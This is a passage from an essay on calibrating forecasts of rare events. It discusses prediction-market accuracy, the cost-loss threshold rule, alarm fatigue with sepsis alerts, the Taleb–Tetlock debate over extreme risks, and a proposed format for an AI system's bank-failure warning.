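For human forecasts of world events, the largest body of evidence is the analysis of a million questions and contracts mentioned earlier. Dickerson, Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the analysis covers 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts span twelve fields and look ahead from a few hours to several years.

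The forecasts were well calibrated overall. *The knowability of the future*, the study's preprint, reports that they became calibrated early, when information was still scarce. NEWSru.co.il says this happened in the first quarter of a contract's life. After that, forecasts improved mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen.

Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, writes of this result, "Can't beat that." Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, finds this enthusiasm annoying because calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. But the markets' later gains in telling events apart show that they carry information.

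The biases matter more for extreme forecasts. The platforms overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of election events. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. If, for example, conflicts priced at 10% happened 7% of the time and election events priced at 10% happened 13% of the time, a chart with equal numbers of both would show perfect calibration at 10%. An operator who shrinks an AI's forecasts toward market prices would bring such biases into the corrected forecasts.

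Technology markets can run high overall even though forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, because these markets also cover questions such as whether a company will launch a product by a deadline. It would therefore be a mistake to lower a forecast about AI research because technology markets as a whole run high. Good calibration on average also doesn't guarantee good forecasts in a particular subject. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, found that markets predicted infectious disease outcomes less well than simple baselines did.

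Even a million forecasts may be too few to test very small probabilities. If 1% of them were at 0.1%, there would be 10,000, the number needed to detect that events happen twice as often as forecast. But the number of independent questions is much smaller, because one election can produce a separate contract for each of twenty candidates, and a single war can settle hundreds of contracts at once. Dividing the questions among twelve fields leaves even fewer in each.

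### When there are too few outcomes

The simplest remedy is to pool small probabilities for different kinds of events. An operator can add up all of a system's forecasts below 5% and compare the total with the number of events that happened. If the total is 10 but 20 events happened, the forecasts are almost certainly too low on average, because if they were calibrated and the events were independent, 20 or more would happen only about 0.3% of the time. This comparison doesn't show which forecasts are wrong, and forecasts that are too high can still cancel out others that are too low.

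An operator can also get more data by pooling events of different severity. More banks lose a third of their capital than fail, and a system that misjudges the large losses probably misjudges the failures too. Statisticians also fit a standard curve to moderately extreme outcomes and extend it to the worst ones. The extension is reliable only if the worst outcomes have the same causes as the moderate ones, and a bank run may have little in common with a bad year for lending.

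Pooling data from similar places is safer if the analyst groups them by their records. Wessel and colleagues sorted their 124 stations into four clusters with similar winds and fitted one set of parameters to each. That gave the model more gales to learn from than any single station could, without treating a sheltered valley like an exposed headland.

Simulations can be replayed many times from the same point, whereas a real-world question resolves only once. Researchers replayed each Freeciv game 1,000 times from the same turn. An event with a true chance of 2% would have happened about 20 times, rather than the 10 implied by a forecast of 1%, so a single 1% forecast could be tested as thoroughly as a thousand real-world ones. Testing a forecast of 0.1% would take about 10,000 replays, which requires only more computing time. However, a system that is perfectly calibrated in a simulator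 can still misjudge real risks that the simulator leaves out, such as bank runs.

Consistency checks can reveal errors in a system's predictions without any data on outcomes. Suppose a system gives a bank a 1% chance of failing in each of the next ten years if it has survived until then. The chance of failure over the decade should be 9.6%, so if the system gives 3% when asked about the decade directly, at least one of its answers is wrong. An operator can also ask for the chance that each of 1,000 banks will fail this year and, separately, for the expected number of failures. The individual probabilities must add up to that number, even if the failures are strongly correlated. If they add up to 40 but the system gives an expected number of 12, there is a large error in its answers.

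The past rate of about ten failures a year would be a reason to distrust the individual forecasts rather than the estimate of the total. But a system that halved all of its small probabilities and its estimate of the total would still pass this consistency check.

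## Separating the probability from the decision to warn

When events are rare, there is often too little data to tell whether a bank's chance of failing is 6% or 30%, but its supervisor still has to decide what to do. Sometimes the decision is the same either way. People who argue about shrinking extreme forecasts often confuse how likely an event is with whether to act on it, and separating the two questions resolves much of the disagreement.

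### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*. A supervisor who takes it pays *C* whether or not the bank would have failed. One who doesn't take it pays *L* if the bank fails and nothing if it survives, which averages *p* × *L* when the probability of failure is *p*. The precaution is cheaper on average when *C* < *p* × *L*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose the preventable loss is $100 million. The table compares an AI system's 30% forecast with the same forecast shrunk halfway toward a 1% base rate in log-odds.

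| Supervisor's threshold | Forecast of 30% | Shrunk to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the precaution costs $2 million) | Act | Act |
| 10% (the precaution costs $10 million) | Act | Don't act |
| 50% (habit) | Don't act | Don't act |

Shrinkage prevents the warning only in the middle row, where the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In the last row, a badly chosen threshold prevents the warning even without shrinkage.

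In the middle row, the supervisor still needs a rough idea of which forecast is better. If the true chance is 30%, skipping the $10 million precaution costs an extra $20 million on average. If it is 6%, taking the precaution wastes $4 million on average. The supervisor should therefore take the precaution if there is more than a one in six chance that 30% is correct.

Shrinking a forecast has the same effect on decisions as raising the threshold. A supervisor with a 10% threshold who receives forecasts shrunk in this way will act only when the original forecast was above 55%. This improves decisions if the original forecasts were too extreme. But an operator who shrinks them to avoid complaints about false alarms is changing every user's threshold without telling anyone. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European weather centre, shows that a forecast's value depends on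 each user's cost-loss ratio, so one accuracy score can't measure its value to all of them. Users with different thresholds can share the same calibrated probability, so there is good reason to correct forecasts only for accuracy and let users account for their own costs.

### Thresholds in practice

Few people set thresholds this way. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, complain that medical researchers often choose them ad hoc or by a purely statistical rule. Their example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the chance of death or severe harm at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for a healthy patient who has a needless operation. The threshold is then

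cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + benefit of catching a real case)

which is 5/(5 + 80), or 6%. (In the bank example a false alarm costs *C* and catching a real failure saves *L* − *C*, so the formula gives *C*/*L* again.)

The next table applies the model's published accuracy to 1,000 patients, 410 of whom have cancer.

| Threshold | Cancers missed | Needless operations | Patients who die or suffer severe harm |
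|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, from the costs | 8 | 230 | 80 |
| 31%, fewest errors | 49 | 89 | 105 |
| 50% | 98 | 59 | 143 |

The 31% threshold minimizes wrong classifications, but it treats a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation. An editorial in a medical AI journal, *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies*, warns that the common default of 50% is not always a good choice either. Lowering this model's threshold from 50% to 6% would spare about 63 patients in 1,000, if the estimates of harm from each type of error are right, without changing any of its probabilities.

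Another popular rule maximizes the Youden index, which adds the share of sick patients a test catches to the share of healthy patients it clears. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that the index implies a cost ratio that depends on how common the disease is. For a disease that affects 1% of people, it treats one missed case as equal to 99 false alarms. That ratio may be reasonable for some diseases, but prevalence is a strange basis for choosing it.

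Users may also have unstated thresholds. A supervisor who treats every probability below 10% as zero will ignore the 6% forecast even when the precaution costs only $2 million. Some evidence that people do this comes from a 1977 study by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues of people's reluctance to insure against unlikely disasters. Shrinkage can lead such users to ignore a warning that the cost-loss rule would still justify.

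Inflating the forecast to get users' attention would mislead everyone who takes the number literally. It could also lead to more false positives. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, so an operator can't assume that users will always underreact. It is safer to state 6% and add that this is six times the usual rate and three times the level at which a $2 million precaution pays for itself.

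### False alarms

A low threshold produces many false alarms, and people may stop responding to them. Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's fable. Sending six villagers out for an hour at $10 each costs $60, and losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600, so the boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers stopped responding when about 67% were.

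Roulston and Smith then work out the best threshold when false alarms reduce the response. In the simplest version, forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, precautions cost almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold *t*. Warnings then prevent an average loss of

*t* × (1 − *t*²)/2 × *L*

where the first factor is the share who respond and the second comes from adding up all the probabilities above *t*. This is largest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%. If everyone responded to every warning, the best threshold would be close to zero. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it.

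Roulston and Smith's fuller model gives less support to such a high threshold for rare events. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and fairly tolerant users, a threshold of about 30% cut average costs by more than half compared with a threshold of 1%. But when high-probability forecasts were rare and users were intolerant enough of false alarms to justify a threshold of 60%, raising the threshold cut costs by less than 5%, because such users respond only to near-certain forecasts, which almost never occur. The model also relies on an assumption about how compliance changes with the threshold, a relationship they call poorly understood.

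Hospitals provide evidence of *alarm fatigue*, the tendency of staff to respond less when they get too many alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies that examined alerts from patient monitors. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and sometimes switched them off.

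Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, measured alert fatigue among 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, using data on almost 1.3 million on-screen reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall over time, so the clinicians were not simply getting used to them. The study was observational, and clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways, but it suggests that cutting repeats could raise acceptance without changing any of the probabilities.

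Cutting alerts carelessly can do harm, however. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a widely used system that scores patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. There were six false alerts for every true one when each patient was counted once, and 24 when predictions were counted hour by hour. They then simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do. The chance that the system would rank a true case above a false one fell from 62% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts caused later, correct ones to be muted. Because the system was running silently, the study can't show how staff would have responded.

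Six false alerts for every true one may still be acceptable. Responding to the alerts is worthwhile on average if the burden of checking a patient is less than about a seventh of the benefit of early treatment. With 24 false alerts for every true one, the burden has to be less than a twenty-fifth of the benefit.

The same cutoff can also catch different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied the same model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. The cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100. These scores are not probabilities, so a hospital can't compare them with a cost-loss ratio until it has checked how often patients with each score develop sepsis.

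The burden of responding to an alert also changes. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused alerts from an earlier version of the model in April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. When staff are short, even accurate alerts can be disruptive because each response takes time from other patients. That is a reason to raise the alert threshold during a crisis, but the shortage doesn't make any patient less likely to have sepsis.

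The cost of a false alarm should therefore include alarm fatigue. If each needless $2 million precaution also makes people ignore later warnings, at an average cost of $3 million, the threshold rises from 2% to about 5%, and the bank's 6% still exceeds it. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (2016) describes an emergency department that openly made this kind of adjustment. False alarms from an earlier tool had put clinicians off, so the department chose a cutoff meant to avoid alert fatigue. The new system caught 76% of cases, just short of its 80% target.

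### Taleb and Tetlock on extreme losses

The cost-loss rule requires an estimate of *L*, and Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, thinks probability forecasting fails at this step. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019), he describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. The trader is being consistent, because with a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, the average change is a fall of 2.3%.

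For losses above a threshold *K*, write *P*(*x*) for the probability that the loss exceeds *x*. The average contribution of those losses is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, taken from *K* upward

The first term is the probability times the loss at the threshold, and the second is what that calculation leaves out. If *P*(*x*) is proportional to *x* to the power −α, the total is α/(α − 1) times the first term. That is 1.5 times when α is 3 and 7.7 times when α is 1.15. When α is 1 or less, the total is infinite, and Taleb puts pandemics and wars in this group. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the actual average is finite, but it depends almost entirely on the very worst cases.

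This can change the decision about the bank. Suppose that nine failures in ten cost $60 million and the tenth costs $460 million, for an average of $100 million. A $10 million precaution is then worth taking only if the chance of failure is above 10%. If the tenth failure would instead spread to other banks and cost $4.6 billion, the average rises to $514 million and the threshold falls to about 2%. The precaution is now worth taking at the forecast 6%, although the chance of failure hasn't changed.

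Past losses may be a poor guide to that average. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) say in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that for one distribution with α of about 1.13, it takes 100 trillion observations to estimate the mean as reliably as 30 do for a bell curve. Cooke recently gave this argument some support with simulations in which averages of fat-tailed samples may never stabilize. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also said superforecasting was a "masquerade" because it used tournaments to assess extreme risks that need a specialized branch of statistics.

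Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answer that the tournaments never had that purpose. They were meant to improve intelligence analysts' probabilities for events in the near future, and nobody has to choose between better probabilities and preparing for extremes. They propose a division of labour in which analysts estimate probabilities and policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. Better forecasting lowers the number of false alarms for any given share of real threats caught, as in their rough illustration:

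| Real threats caught | False alarms among non-threats, superforecasters | False alarms among non-threats, regular forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The last row supports Taleb's side more than theirs. Someone determined to catch nearly every threat will raise the alarm almost all the time, and better forecasters will prevent few of the false alarms.

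But Tetlock and colleagues make a strong case against precaution without probabilities. Someone can invent a catastrophe story about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, and rejecting the far-fetched ones means judging how likely they are. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo accept that some risk claims are frivolous and limit their precautions to threats that can multiply and endanger a whole system. That limit rules out many threats, but somebody still has to decide whether a new virus or a bank's troubles are likely enough to spread.

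*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023), a reply, denies that the two approaches are complementary. It argues that being good at predicting the probability gives no information about the expected loss, because a change in the distribution can make large losses both rarer and much worse. This claim is too strong, because the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the average loss when the event happens. If the probability rises tenfold and the average loss stays the same, the expected loss also rises tenfold.

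Taleb and colleagues ask what practical difference it would make to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues, on the other side, ask what a prudent president would have done if intelligence briefings in autumn 2019 had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. By the cost-loss rule, the first change matters only for precautions with a cost-loss ratio between 15% and 17%. The second matters for every precaution with a ratio between 1% and 10%, and there are probably many of those.

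The second example works only if forecasters can tell 1% from 10%, which Tetlock and colleagues concede is uncertain. The tournament questions were about events that experts had put between 10% and 90%, and no one had tested whether the same selection and training would work for rarer events. Thresholds for catastrophes are mostly below 10%.

Taleb and colleagues also say that "warning is not predicting". In June 2020, Anthony Fauci, a senior US health official, warned that infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and colleagues read this as a statement of what might happen without action. Similarly, if a bank supervisor acts on a warning that a bank will fail and the bank survives, a simple scorecard records a false alarm, even if the supervisor's action saved it. A forecast meant as a warning should therefore state what it assumes people will do.

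### What a warning could contain

An AI system could give its users more than one number. Here is a complete report for the bank, with invented figures.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | The bank fails within a year if the supervisor takes no new action |
| Reference class | 10,000 yearly bank records with 100 failures, a rate of 1% |
| Before correction | 30% |
| After correction | 6%, halfway to 1% in log-odds, because the system's past bank forecasts were too extreme |
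| Evidence and its likelihood ratios | Unreported losses on property loans (6); withdrawals by large depositors (7) |
| Forecast without each item | 2.6% without the loan losses; 2.4% without the withdrawals |
| Another reasonable class | Banks with heavy property lending, a rate of 8%, which gives 16% after correction |
| What would change the forecast | An audit of the loans: 21% if it confirms the losses, 2.6% if it rules them out |
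| Chance that the audit confirms them | 20% |
| Loss if the bank fails | $60 million in nine cases out of ten, $460 million in the tenth |

The report makes no recommendation because the threshold depends on the user. A supervisor whose precaution costs $2 million should take it. A $10 million precaution is justified at 16% but not at 6%, so the supervisor should first decide which reference class fits this bank. The report includes the original 30% so that readers with reason to give the evidence more weight than the correction gives it can see what the correction removed.

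The audit entries can also be used to check the forecast. A 20% chance of moving to 21% and an 80% chance of moving to 2.6% average out to about 6%, which matches the current forecast. If the average were 12%, the system should already have raised its forecast. The same entries can be used to value the audit. There is a one in five chance that it confirms the losses, in which case the $10 million precaution will save about $21 million on average, a gain of $11 million. A supervisor who would otherwise do nothing should therefore be willing to pay up to about $2 million for the audit, provided the result comes in time.

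Researchers have tested how some of these entries affect forecast accuracy, including corrections fitted to past forecasts and, in the LEAP system, weighing each item of evidence separately. But in those tests they did not evaluate the decisions people made with the forecasts.

There is less reason to trust the entries that begin with "if". Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that the systems were improving but still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, and until its results are available, an operator should treat the 21% and the 2.6% as rougher estimates than the 6%.

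The format as a whole is only a proposal. It might help users think about the problem as well as answer it, which Harford considers a large part of forecasting's value. It might also add text that tired nurses dismiss. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a president would be more likely to act on a warning if the briefers had a measured track record, but they pose this as a question and have no data on it. A hospital could run a trial by adding the evidence and the next test to a random half of its sepsis alerts, then comparing how often staff respond to true and false alerts in each half.
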